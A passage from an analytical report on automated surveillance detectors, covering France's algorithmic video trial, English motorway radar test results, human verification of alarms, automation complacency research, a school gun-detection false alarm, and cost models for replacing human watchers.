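Parliament has nevertheless kept the trial going. Its original legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, the Constitutional Council rejected a first extension that April because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to 2027.

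A broad public order law known as RIPOST included a third extension. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued in *Amendement N° CL318* (2026) that the evaluations had shown the software to be ineffective. The National Assembly's law committee adopted their amendment in June 2026, deleting the extension, but Parliament later restored it. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Caure, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) records that negotiators from the two houses dropped a separate plan to let shops use such software. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August.

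According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the trial now runs until 2030. The authorities can use the software at public events and now also around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months, up from one, and they can renew it for as long as the threat lasts. In September 2026, the minister had yet to publish the list of buildings, and it was unclear which companies would supply the software or whether the evaluation committee would continue. A separate Senate bill from May 2026, the *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, would make the technology generally available.

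The deployment is still legally an experiment, but it runs for seven years with no set standard for success, so no result would end it. A limited search found no counts from the period after the committee's report.

### Radar on English motorways

The English system detects stopped vehicles with radar, not video. It is still relevant because its operator, the government-owned company National Highways, set numerical requirements in advance and then had to report whether the system met them.

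The radar covers "all lane running" motorways, where traffic uses the former hard shoulder as a permanent lane. A driver who breaks down and cannot reach an emergency area may have to stop in moving traffic. In its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023), the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), says that the radar alerts a control room and that electronic signs automatically warn approaching drivers of a reported obstruction. An operator then finds the vehicle on camera and decides whether to close the lane.

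The system therefore combines two of the roles a machine can have. It puts up the warning without verification, since a needless warning does little harm, and leaves the lane closure to a person. National Highways set three requirements:

- The radar must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles.
- Fewer than 15% of alerts may be false.
- Detection must take no more than 20 seconds.

National Highways tests each stretch of road when it opens and once a year afterwards. Reviewers look for stopped vehicles in 24 hours of recorded camera footage and compare them with the radar's alerts. The French users mostly left out this step. With it, the detection rate accounts for stopped vehicles that the radar missed, at least where a camera was pointing the right way.

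### Failure in 2022 and the software fix

In December 2022, ORR reported that the system was underperforming on roads where it was already in use. ORR was particularly concerned about the number of false alerts. It called for rapid improvement in the detection rate, the share of false alerts and the time to detect, and National Highways promised to meet its requirements by the end of June 2023.

One cause of the false alerts was queuing traffic, where a car could set off an alert each time it stopped. National Highways adjusted the radar software and filtered out these repeated alerts. It tried the changes on three stretches of the M1, M6 and M20, and installed them everywhere else by 14 June. A separate traffic monitoring system also suppresses alerts when traffic slows to 40 miles an hour or less. This spares operators many alerts, but they may get none for a car that breaks down in a slow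 queue, though the danger is smaller there because the vehicles behind are moving slowly.

ORR published the results of new tests on 21 stretches, which reviewers had carried out between June and October 2023.

| Region | Detected (at least 80%) | False alerts (below 15%) | Average time (under 20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 93% | 3% | 10.8 s |
| South East | 91% | 4% | 8.5 s |
| Midlands | 88% | 8% | 13.9 s |
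| North West | 87% | 4% | 15.3 s |
| Yorkshire and North East | 76% | 13% | 9.7 s |
| All regions | 89% | 6% | 12.2 s |

The national averages met all three requirements, and ORR reported in its summary that the targets were being met. But Yorkshire and the North East missed the detection target, with 76%. Because that is a regional average, at least one stretch of road there must have scored 76% or lower. The 93% in the East does not help a driver who breaks down on that stretch. The requirement should have stated whether it applied to the country, to each region or to each road.

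The time requirement had a similar flaw. One document required detection within 20 seconds, which sounds like a limit for every vehicle, but National Highways reported an average of 12.2 seconds. That average could include some vehicles that took a minute to detect. ORR therefore asked what share of vehicles the radar detected within 20 seconds, and the answer was 92%. This cannot be a share of all stopped vehicles, because the radar detected only 89% of them. If it is a share of the detected vehicles, the radar detected about 82% of all stopped vehicles within 20 seconds.

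### The alerts that the retest left out

National Highways had also changed its test method, so the figures for 2022 and 2023 are not directly comparable. It now excluded alerts from outside the radar's intended coverage area and alerts that reviewers could not fully verify from the recording. ORR found that the second rule removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%), leaving 564 for measuring detection and delay.

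Most of the unverified alerts were probably unusable because the nearest camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. An operator who received an alert would turn the camera, but too late to record the start of the event. If the camera then showed a stationary car, the alert was almost certainly right, though nobody could tell how long the radar had taken to detect it. If it showed an empty road, the alert might have been false, or the car might have already left. On the M20, over half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds.

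Leaving out all of these cases was more even-handed than counting the cars as successes and ignoring the empty roads, but it left the accuracy of the unverified alerts unknown. If 6% of the 564 verified alerts were false, the system would still have failed the 15% requirement overall if more than about one in six of the unverified alerts was false. The 6% figure doesn't rule this out, though nothing in the report suggests that so many were false, and when ORR's staff visited a control room they saw far fewer false alerts than a year earlier.

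ORR asked whether the new method alone could explain the better results. National Highways applied both the old and new methods to data from the three trial stretches, collected before and after the fix. All three measures improved under both methods. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but the company did not repeat the exercise on the other roads, so the size of the national improvement remains uncertain.

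The sample also included only 112 stops in live lanes, the most dangerous kind. About 80% of the tested stops were in emergency areas, out of the traffic. The detection rate was 89% in both places. With only 112 stops, the true rate in live lanes could plausibly be from about 82% to 94%, so it probably met the requirement, but not by much.

Other parts of the warning process can also fail. The radar system was available 99% of the time, and in a check of 1,719 alarms, 97.1% correctly changed a warning sign. If these failures are independent of one another and of the radar's misses, drivers would get an automatic warning for about 86% of stopped vehicles. National Highways aimed to repair radar faults within 48 hours but did so for only 65% of them. It also had no reliable way to notice problems such as growing trees blocking a radar's view.

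By late 2023, National Highways had tested software that finds stopped vehicles in the recorded footage, with results comparable to those of human reviewers. It planned to use the software in its annual tests and later to consider it as a live supplement to the radar. Using the software could make the annual tests larger, although reviewers would still need to check samples of the video in which it found nothing. A limited search found no test results from 2026, so the 2023 figures may no longer describe the system.

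### What a pass mark changed

Because the English deployment had pass marks, the regulator could show in 2022 that the radar fell short of its operator's own requirements and demand rapid improvement. In France, a precision of 22% for abandoned objects broke no rule. Members of parliament used the same reports to argue variously for extending the trial, ending it and making it permanent.

However, the radar went into use on the roads before it met the pass marks. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because the radar only adds to what people already do. If operators keep using their other sources of information and false alerts don't swamp them, a radar that falls short of its detection target is still better than no radar, though it would be a poor reason to remove a human watcher.

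National Highways also tried to estimate how much the detection rate affects safety. Its risk assessment estimated that the radar would reduce the overall risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%, compared with no radar. A further calculation, which assumed a detection rate of 85% and used data from early installations, put the reduction at 53.1%. If the estimates are right, raising the detection rate by a few percentage points makes little difference to safety, and the money might do more good elsewhere, such as on getting help to the scene sooner. ORR found the method reasonable but said it was unclear how the company would check its assumptions against experience.

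Neither country measured how many of the same events people would have detected without the machine. A radar that meets the fixed 80% requirement could be better or worse than an operator scanning the motorway cameras. Neither set of rules specified a human duty that would end if the machine performed well enough, so even the English pass marks were not reliability milestones. In both countries, the machines sent alerts to control rooms, where people still had to look at the picture and decide what to do.

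## The people who answer the alarms

A site that ends continuous viewing usually still employs people to verify alarms. They can reject a true alarm, answer it too late or pass on the wrong message. The owner therefore has to test the machine and its responders together to measure how many events the site will respond to.

### Joint recall

The share of events that get a response is

joint recall = machine recall × share of true alarms that people accept.

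If a machine detects 95% of events and people accept 90% of its true alarms, their joint recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Together they miss 14.5% of events, almost three times the 5% that the machine misses alone.

This assumes that verification is independent of detection, unless the 90% was measured on the machine's own alarms. If a supplier measures how often guards accept clear clips of people climbing, the result will probably be too high, because the machine will also detect some faint figures at the edge of the picture, which guards are more likely to dismiss as shadows.

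On the north fence, the machine detected 18 of 20 crossings and the full team of guards detected 15. If the guards wrongly reject three of the machine's 18 true alarms, the site catches 15 crossings, the same number as without the machine, and if they reject four, it catches fewer.

In return, verification prevents needless responses. Suppose the guards accept 16 of the 18 true alarms and two of the 42 false ones. They dismiss two real crossings but avoid 40 needless trips to the fence, and 16 of their 18 responses (89%) are to real crossings.

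People who verify alerts can't catch events that the software misses. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. An injured student alleges that gun-detection software from the company Omnilert was running but didn't identify the handgun before the first shot. No court has established this, but if it's true, Omnilert's reviewers had no alert to check before the shooting began.

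Responders also add delay. An intruder needed 15 seconds to reach the warehouse door, and the machine raised an alarm within that time for 16 of the 20 climbs. If a guard takes seven seconds to open the clip and judge it, the alarm has to sound within eight seconds, and only ten of the climbs triggered one that quickly. The share of climbs caught in time falls from 80% to 50%, even if the guard never makes a mistake.

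### What false alarms do to the response

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it's silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect), while misses tend to reduce reliance. In an unattended watch, the site relies on the machine completely and the guards may never learn of its misses, but their compliance can change from week to week.

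Officers in Cannes left 31% of the film festival's alerts unreviewed. If they skipped alerts at random, the joint recall of the machine and the officers was at most 69%, even if the machine detected every event. People can also stop using a detector altogether. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off Wi-AI, a system it had agreed to help train, after the system repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns. Wi-AI may not use video, but a school could switch off a camera system for the same reason.

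Experimental results are less consistent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. For every 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

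That conclusion may not hold for a fence where real events are rare. More than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so 72% of the alerts in the second experiment were correct. The north fence's alarms are correct 30% of the time, and alarms from a camera where events are very rare may be correct less than 1% of the time.

*Separation Management*, a 2012 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, describes another experiment, which suggests the opposite. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students one of two aids during a flying task. Both aids were right 60% of the time. One caught every event but gave false alarms for 80% of non-events, and students who used it did far worse than those without an aid. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of events, and it had no statistically significant effect.

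Across the studies for which they had false-alarm rates, Rein and colleagues found a weak tendency for aids with more false alarms to help less. When they removed four extreme results, the tendency reversed. So there is no general figure for how many false alarms people will tolerate before they stop answering. Each site has to measure this itself, over a period long enough for the guards to grow tired of the system.

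### Complacency and its opposite

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it's usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

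Guards can be complacent without being lazy. If a machine has been right 99 times out of 100 and the phone is ringing, it is sensible to answer the phone instead of checking the machine's work, and this will usually turn out well. The problem is therefore hard to solve by telling guards to try harder.

People can also trust a good machine too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present with help from an aid that gave its own answer and a level of certainty. With a threshold that favoured neither kind of error, the aid could detect about 93% of signals with a false alarm rate of about 7%. Yet participants performed poorly with it, close to the least efficient of the ways the researchers modelled for combining the two judgments. Pairs of people worked together considerably better. The researchers attribute the poor performance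 with the aid to strong disuse, meaning that participants gave its answers too little weight.

Wickens and Colcombe describe a similar pattern in earlier work. When the machine was more reliable than the person, the two together did better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had always followed the machine.

When verifying alarms, a complacent guard accepts every one, so recall stays the same but more false alarms lead to a response. A guard who distrusts the machine rejects true alarms, which lowers the joint recall of guard and machine. A test of verification therefore needs both true and false alarms, in roughly the proportions that guards get at work. If all the alarms in the test were true, a guard who always pressed "accept" would get a perfect score.

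### The 70% figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined studies of diagnostic aids, which tell people whether a problem is present, and found that aids less than about 70% reliable were more likely to harm performance than improve it. That figure looks like a ready-made reliability milestone. Rein and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a different set of studies and a finer measure of how much each aid helped.

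| | Wickens and Dixon | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 | 12 |
| Comparisons of people with and without an aid | 35 | 34 |
| What they measured | Whether the aid made a statistically significant difference | How large the difference was |
| Break-even reliability | 70% | 65% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63% to 77% | 39% to 72% |

The tasks listed in the second analysis included flying, driving, operating drones, air traffic control, identifying friend or foe, screening baggage and searching artificial displays, but not watching security cameras. Many participants were students, and the baggage screeners were volunteers who had never done the job.

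The break-even point also depends on two studies by the same research group, which used very similar tasks and produced all nine harmful effects in the second analysis. Without them, Rein and colleagues couldn't have calculated a break-even point, because no aid in the other ten studies made people perform worse.

Even a precise figure wouldn't show when people can stop watching the video. Both analyses included only studies in which people could see all the raw information the machine had, so the figure shows only when an aid helps someone who is still watching.

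"Reliability" is also different from recall. It is the share of all the machine's decisions that are right, including its decisions to stay silent:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all decisions.

Suppose the north fence machine makes one decision a minute. In 1,000 hours it makes 60,000 decisions, and a crossing starts in at most 20 of those minutes. A machine that never raised an alarm would be right at least 59,980 times, for a reliability of 99.97%. One aid in the second analysis had a reliability of 95% although it detected only 40% of targets. It still helped the people using it, but a site would be reckless to use it without a person also watching.

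The FAA ran into this problem when it wanted to know whether its program for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. The program's reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the break-even point when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no alert, and below the whole interval when they counted none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which of these cases to count.

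### Watching beside a good detector

An owner who doubts the machine may keep people watching as well, so that either can raise the alarm. This looks like the safest choice, because a watcher might catch what the machine misses or notice something that nobody defined as an event, like the boys in Huntingdon. In the studies behind the 70% figure, people who could see everything usually did better with a reasonably accurate aid than without one, which gives this arrangement some support.

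How much the watcher adds depends on the machine's misses:

added recall = machine's miss rate × share of those misses that the watcher detects.

If the machine misses 30% of events and the watcher detects 55% of those, the watcher raises the overall detection rate by 16.5 percentage points. If the machine misses 5%, the gain is 2.75 points. Both gains are probably smaller in practice, because events that are hard for a machine to detect are often hard for people too.

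The argument against this arrangement is that guards may stop watching closely because a good machine leaves them few events to catch. In the earlier example of a hundred cameras with very rare events, the machine missed one event every 200 hours, so a guard working 40 hours a week would have a chance to catch one about every five weeks. The machine's alarms, the phone and the gate also compete for the guard's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions. If the guard comes to detect only 10% of the machine's misses, the site is paying for watching that raises the detection rate by half a percentage point.

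The evidence for this decay is good in general but indirect for cameras. It comes largely from simulated flying and similar tasks, and no study described here followed guards for months as they worked with a modern video detector. The disuse experiment also raises doubt, because people who give a machine too little weight may keep looking for themselves. But its participants had to answer on every trial, whereas a guard can go a whole night without having to decide anything.

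A site can measure how much its guards' own watching still contributes by staging crossings and withholding the machine's alarm for some of them, with a supervisor ready to step in. A high detection rate on the crossings without alarms is a reason to keep the guards watching. If the rate is very low, the owner shouldn't count the guards as a second safeguard, and the site would be safer if everyone knew that it depended on the machine.

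### The alert that three people cancelled

On 20 October 2025, police officers went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of an alert that its reviewers had already cancelled. The school used Omnilert's software on its cameras. Four teenagers were outside eating crisps after football practice. According to their lawsuit, officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched them and found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

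The timeline combines Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with Matthews's account.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in one student's hand, and Omnilert's reviewers forward the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
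| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The software made the first error. According to the lawsuit, it put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Maryland's inspector general for education found that it had reacted to a combination of hand movement, the object's position and reflections. Omnilert's reviewers then let the alert through. But the school system had a further check for such cases, which gave the right answer within two minutes.

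The process failed after verification, when the cancellation didn't reach everyone who had received the alert. The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal, who was meant to receive it only for information, opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds.

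By then, the alert had become a report of an armed person, which a school's police officer had passed on to the precinct. The officers the precinct sent had not seen the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

Complacency is therefore a poor explanation for the main failure. Omnilert's reviewers may have forwarded the alert out of complacency, but they may equally have been cautious about a possible gun. Sending the alert to more people probably made the system less safe, because anyone who missed the cancellation could restart the response. The school system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At that volume, an error that affected one in 1,000 cancelled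 alerts could have happened several times.

Matthews points out that some of the other 99% of alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all errors by the software. Omnilert's staff had filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections. If the two figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one initial detection in 2,500 led to a necessary call to the police.

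The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The students' lawyers go further in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, asking that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Their proposal is more likely to work than training alone, because it doesn't depend on a worried principal noticing a message on a small screen. But it would work only if the dispatcher knew that the report had started with a machine. A site can test this by cancelling some staged alarms and seeing whether anyone still responds.

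### Taking the watch back

Guards who only verify alarms practise judging short clips that a machine has picked out. They no longer practise choosing cameras or searching an ordinary scene for something wrong, skills they need again when the machine fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Automation helps when it's correct and hurts when it fails.

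Direct evidence of skill loss among camera operators is hard to find. In the diamond-plant experiment, operators from sites that relied heavily on alarms detected fewer thefts than those who searched video themselves. This hints at skill loss but doesn't show that using alarms made anyone worse, because the first group may never have had the skill, and their employers may have selected and trained them for different work.

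According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that periodically returning control to people can prevent complacency. At the warehouse, guards could watch the fence without the machine's alarms for part of some shifts, while a supervisor still receives them. The owner would also learn whether the guards can still match their old baseline.

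A site that cuts its night team from four guards to one to save money can't return to its earlier level of monitoring when the server crashes, even if the remaining guard has stayed in practice. In the prison-camera experiment, detection had already fallen sharply at 16 monitors, and a lone guard might have a hundred. The owner can decide in advance which few cameras the guard should watch during a failure, and whom to call in if it lasts.

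The guard also needs a warning when the machine stops working. On the north fence, the machine is down 1.5% of the time, or about 131 hours a year. At the usual rate, two or three crossings would happen in those hours, and the machine would miss about 17 more while working normally, so short, random outages are the smaller problem there. A failure that lasts for weeks, or one that an intruder causes, is much more serious, and the site would then depend on what its guards could still do.

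## How much reliability is enough

A machine is reliable enough to take over monitoring when the yearly cost of its misses, false alarms and staffing is lower than that of the site's best alternative. The recall it needs therefore differs from site to site. Some losses are too rare to estimate, and others fall on people who have no say in the decision, so some organisations use a simpler standard, such as a fixed detection rate.

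### Comparing yearly losses

Every arrangement, human or automated, has an expected yearly loss:

L = E(1 − R)M + FA + S

Here E is the number of events a year, R is recall and M is the loss per missed event. F is the number of false alarms a year, A is the cost of each, and S is the cost of staffing.

Suppose a freight depot has 50 thefts a year. A missed theft costs £100,000 and a false alarm costs £50. These figures and those in the table are invented.

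| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 85% |
| Missed thefts a year | 15 | 7.5 |
| Loss from missed thefts | £1,500,000 | £750,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | £10,000 (200 a year) | £50 × F |
| Staffing | £600,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £2,110,000 | £850,000 + £50 × F |

The two totals are equal when the machine's false alarms cost £1,260,000. The machine is therefore cheaper below 25,200 false alarms a year, or about 2.9 an hour. At the north fence's rate of 0.042 per camera-hour, a site could have 68 cameras and stay below that limit.

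The limit of 25,200 false alarms a year is probably too high. The machine detects 42.5 thefts a year, so the guards would get almost 600 false alarms for each true one and might start dismissing the true ones. R should therefore be the joint recall of the machine and the people who answer its alarms. If they wrongly dismiss one true alarm in five, joint recall falls to 68% and the limit drops to 8,200 false alarms a year, fewer than one an hour.

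The staffing figure also needs checking, because keeping one seat filled day and night takes more than four full-time people, and £100,000 is unlikely to pay for them. The depot must be relying on someone who is already there for another job, so the £50 per false alarm has to cover the interruption to that job. If S already includes the person's time, A shouldn't include it again.

There are two ways to add the cost of delay. If an alarm is useless after a certain moment, as when a thief has driven off, the owner can count late alarms as misses. If the loss grows gradually, as in a fire, the owner can add a term for the events that people or the machine detect:

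cost of delay = E × R × c × t

where c is the cost per minute and t is the average number of minutes until someone responds. At £2,000 a minute, with an average of three minutes for people and one for the machine, delay would cost the depot £210,000 a year with people and £85,000 with the machine. The difference raises the original limit from 25,200 false alarms to 27,700.

The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. If the machine gave 200 false alarms a year, as the people do, it could have a recall of 60% and still cost the depot no more than they do, because the saving in wages would cover the five extra thefts it missed each year. That may be acceptable if the depot owns the goods, but on a motorway the operator would keep the savings while drivers bore the extra risk.

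Better recall wouldn't answer every objection. La Quadrature du Net, for example, argues that France is introducing the software in small steps that prevent a real public debate.

### A rare event that the machine always misses

Suppose the depot also has a fuel store, which somebody tries to set alight about once every 20 years. If nobody raises the alarm in time, the loss is £50 million. The machine always misses these attempts because its supplier built it to detect thefts. People detect 70% of the arson attempts, the same share as for thefts.

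| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss without arson | £2,110,000 | £850,000 + false alarms |
| Expected yearly loss from arson | £750,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Total | £2,860,000 | £3,350,000 + false alarms |

Using people is now £490,000 a year cheaper, even if the machine never gives a false alarm. Yet the machine's overall recall has fallen only from 85% to 84.9%. A test on several hundred real events would probably not include any arson attempts.

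The result depends on how often arson happens and what share of attempts people would detect, and the depot can't measure either well. With no false alarms, the machine becomes cheaper again if arson happens less than about once in 28 years, or if people would detect fewer than about half of the attempts. Twenty years of records without an attempt wouldn't show whether arson is that rare. The 70% detection rate for people is also doubtful, since people tend to miss a larger share of rare events. The owner should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

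Averaging also equates one loss of £50 million with losing £2.5 million a year, although the single loss could bankrupt the company. If the depot can insure against arson, the extra premium for an unattended watch may be a better figure. A heat sensor at the fuel store might be cheaper than either kind of watch.

### Matching people or beating them

One simple standard is that the machine must be at least as good as the people it replaces. NGA's stated aim for military models comes close to this, and the British breast-screening study used a version of it. The best argument for this standard is that it keeps the site at least as safe as before. If a machine also detects 70% of thefts at the depot, with 200 false alarms a year, rejecting it costs £500,000 a year in wages and prevents no thefts.

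A machine can detect as many events as human operators do but miss different ones, such as every theft at one badly lit gate. An equal total is therefore enough only if the machine also matches the operators for each important type of event and part of the site.

A stricter standard requires the machine to be clearly better than people. None of the laws, certification schemes or deployments described so far uses it, but there is a good case for it. Tests tend to overstate how well machines will perform, because staged thieves are often easier to see than real ones and the site will change after the test. Replacing guards is also hard to reverse once the experienced ones have left. Requiring the machine's detection rate to be, say, ten percentage points higher than the guards' leaves room for errors in the test.

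With a large margin, the depot might turn down a machine that is just as good as its guards and go on paying £500,000 a year for no better detection, money it could have spent on lighting or stronger gates. A large margin therefore makes most sense when the guards would leave for good. If they would move to patrols on the same site and could return to the screens within a day, a mistake would do much less harm and a smaller margin would be enough.

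### Fixed levels and events reserved for people

A fixed level of required reliability does not depend on how well the current staff perform. England's motorway operator and South Korea's certification scheme both use one. The argument for a fixed level is strongest where the public depends on the system. A driver who breaks down in a live lane needs a warning just as much whether the control room is understaffed or excellent. A fixed level also gives a regulator a standard to enforce, and sites don't have to measure how well their own staff perform.

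A fixed detection requirement can still lead to the wrong choice. If a depot required 90%, it would reject a machine that detects 85% of thefts and keep people who detect 70%, so it would miss twice as many thefts. At a site with an outstanding team that detects 95% of events, a requirement of 80% would allow a machine that misses four times as many to replace them. Applying the requirement to the whole site, whoever is watching, solves the first problem. A depot that needs 90% would then have to improve its human monitoring too, or combine it with the machine.

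The last standard requires people to keep watching for certain events, however well the machine scores. The best argument for it is that tests can't produce a meaningful score for some events. Arson at the fuel store is too rare to test with real attempts, and testers can't stage an event that nobody has thought of.

The i-LIDS guide left live alerts to a human controller, and French and EU law also leave the final decision to people in some cases. These rules cover what happens after an alarm, but they don't require anyone to watch for events the machine misses.

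Reserving events for people also works only if people detect them. Suppose the depot uses the machine for thefts and pays £300,000 a year for a guard to watch the fuel store. If the guard would detect half of the arson attempts, the total is £2,400,000 plus the cost of false alarms. This is less than the total for people alone if there are fewer than 9,200 false alarms a year. If the guard would detect only one attempt in ten, the guard would prevent £250,000 of expected loss a year, which is less than the guard costs. Staged arson attempts would show which detection rate is closer to the truth.

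For common events with moderate losses, the most reasonable of the four standards is to match the performance of the people now monitoring the video, with a fixed minimum so that a poor team doesn't make the standard too low. A reserved human watch is easier to justify for a short list of named events with very large losses, provided that the site tests the people too. A general rule that someone must always be watching, without a list of events or any testing, could be very expensive and lead to few detections.

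### Cameras that nobody watches

All of these comparisons assume that the machine would replace people watching the video, but often hardly anyone is watching. At any moment, most of SNCF's and Enfield's cameras would go unwatched without a detector.

Suppose a modest detector finds 40% of thefts and gives 10,000 false alarms a year, a little over one an hour. The table uses the depot's other figures.

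| Arrangement | Loss from missed thefts | False alarms and staffing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | £5,000,000 | £0 | £5,000,000 |
| Modest detector | £3,000,000 | £600,000 | £3,600,000 |
| Current people | £1,500,000 | £610,000 | £2,110,000 |

The detector saves £1.4 million a year if nobody was watching, but costs almost £1.5 million more than the current team if it replaces them. The figures therefore support adding it to cameras that the team never looks at, but not using it to replace an attentive team.

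People can find out about a theft even when nobody is watching the video. If passers-by and drivers report 60% of thefts in time, only 20 a year go unreported. If the detector finds 40% of those, it prevents eight losses, and its net saving falls from £1.4 million to £200,000.

Adding a detector can also worsen monitoring of other cameras, because operators who answer its alarms have less time for the screens they chose to view. That loss could cancel out part of the gain. If few of the alarms matter, as at RATP, most of the checking brings no benefit. A trial on unwatched cameras should therefore also measure whether operators detect fewer events on the watched ones.

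Comparing the existing watch with no watch at all can also show that it isn't worth its cost. If a missed theft cost £10,000 instead of £100,000, the depot would lose £500,000 a year with nobody watching and £760,000 with people watching. Before ending the watch, though, the owner would have to consider whether thieves would come more often, raising E, once they knew nobody was watching. A visible human watch may deter some of them.

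Human monitoring can also get worse during a project, for instance if each officer has to cover more and more cameras, as in Stockton. If officers then detect a smaller share of events, a machine can come to match them without having improved. The owner should compare the machine with the human monitoring that the site intends to provide, and treat any earlier decline as a separate problem that could be solved in other ways, such as hiring another operator.

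### One fault on every camera

Machines on a site usually run the same software, so one faulty update can make detection fail on every camera at once. An update might change how the software handles infrared pictures and stop it from detecting people at night. The pictures would look normal and the system would report that it was running. A site can reduce this risk by testing each update before installing it, as Project Maven's team did.

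Guards' lapses are less synchronised than the failures of a single program monitoring every camera. If each of four guards is inattentive 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four are inattentive at once for less than an hour a year. A program that fails 1% of the time leaves every camera unwatched for about 88 hours a year. The guards' lapses aren't fully independent, because a fight on one screen can distract the whole room and everyone may be tired at four in the morning. Even so, a complete lapse across the site is unlikely to last for days.

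If thefts happen at a steady rate, the average number of misses is the same whether the cameras fail together or separately. Each day of complete failure costs the depot about £11,600 in thefts that the machine would otherwise have detected. If the machine gives 10,000 false alarms a year, it would have to fail completely for 65 days a year before human monitoring became cheaper. Ordinary outages are therefore a weak argument against using the machine.

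Shared failure matters more because thieves can exploit it. A gang that finds a guard asleep may get away with one theft, but if the software fails to detect them, they can come back every night until someone notices. The same supplier may also serve hundreds of sites, so a fault that would be a nuisance at one depot could affect a whole region, with too few guards or police officers to cover every site.

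Using different software on neighbouring cameras reduces the risk, at extra cost. It helps less if both suppliers trained their models on similar video, since the models may then miss the same events. People also need to remain able to step in. In their RAND study of Air Force intelligence, Warren and colleagues suggest building datasets to help train analysts. A depot could do this cheaply by keeping recordings of past thefts for guards to practise on.

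### What French and EU law require

Neither the French trial law nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum recall for video detection or requires a person to watch live video continuously. Both deal more with what people can do about the machine's output.

The French law of 2023 (Journal officiel de la République française, 2023) allows the software only to draw attention to the types of event it was programmed to detect. The software must remain under its operators' control at all times, and there must be a set way to interrupt it at any moment. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that authorised staff check each alert and decide what to do before anyone acts.

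These rules don't allow a machine to act without verification. As worded, they don't prevent it from watching the video unattended, because the permanent control they require is over the software, not the video. The law also requires a test in conditions similar to real use, with a validation report, and a register of what was done about each alert. But it sets no minimum performance for the test, so a validation report could record poor recall without breaking any limit in the law.

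Parliament extended the trial in July 2026 and left the paragraph on human control unchanged. How long a site can run the software is less clear. The final text published by the Sénat, the upper house, allowed authorisation at permanently exposed sites to last as long as the authorisation for the cameras, and applied a renewable three-month limit only to exceptional risks. RTL reported that the Constitutional Council struck down several parts of the law in August, and La Quadrature du Net's later summary mentions only the three-month limit. The duration matters because a site that runs the software all year has more reason to stop having people watch the video than one that uses it for a weekend.

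The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor how it is working, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Monitoring a detector could mean checking its alarms and staging test events, without watching every camera.

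Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For these systems, at least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. A detector that reports a person on a fence without identifying anyone doesn't need this double check.

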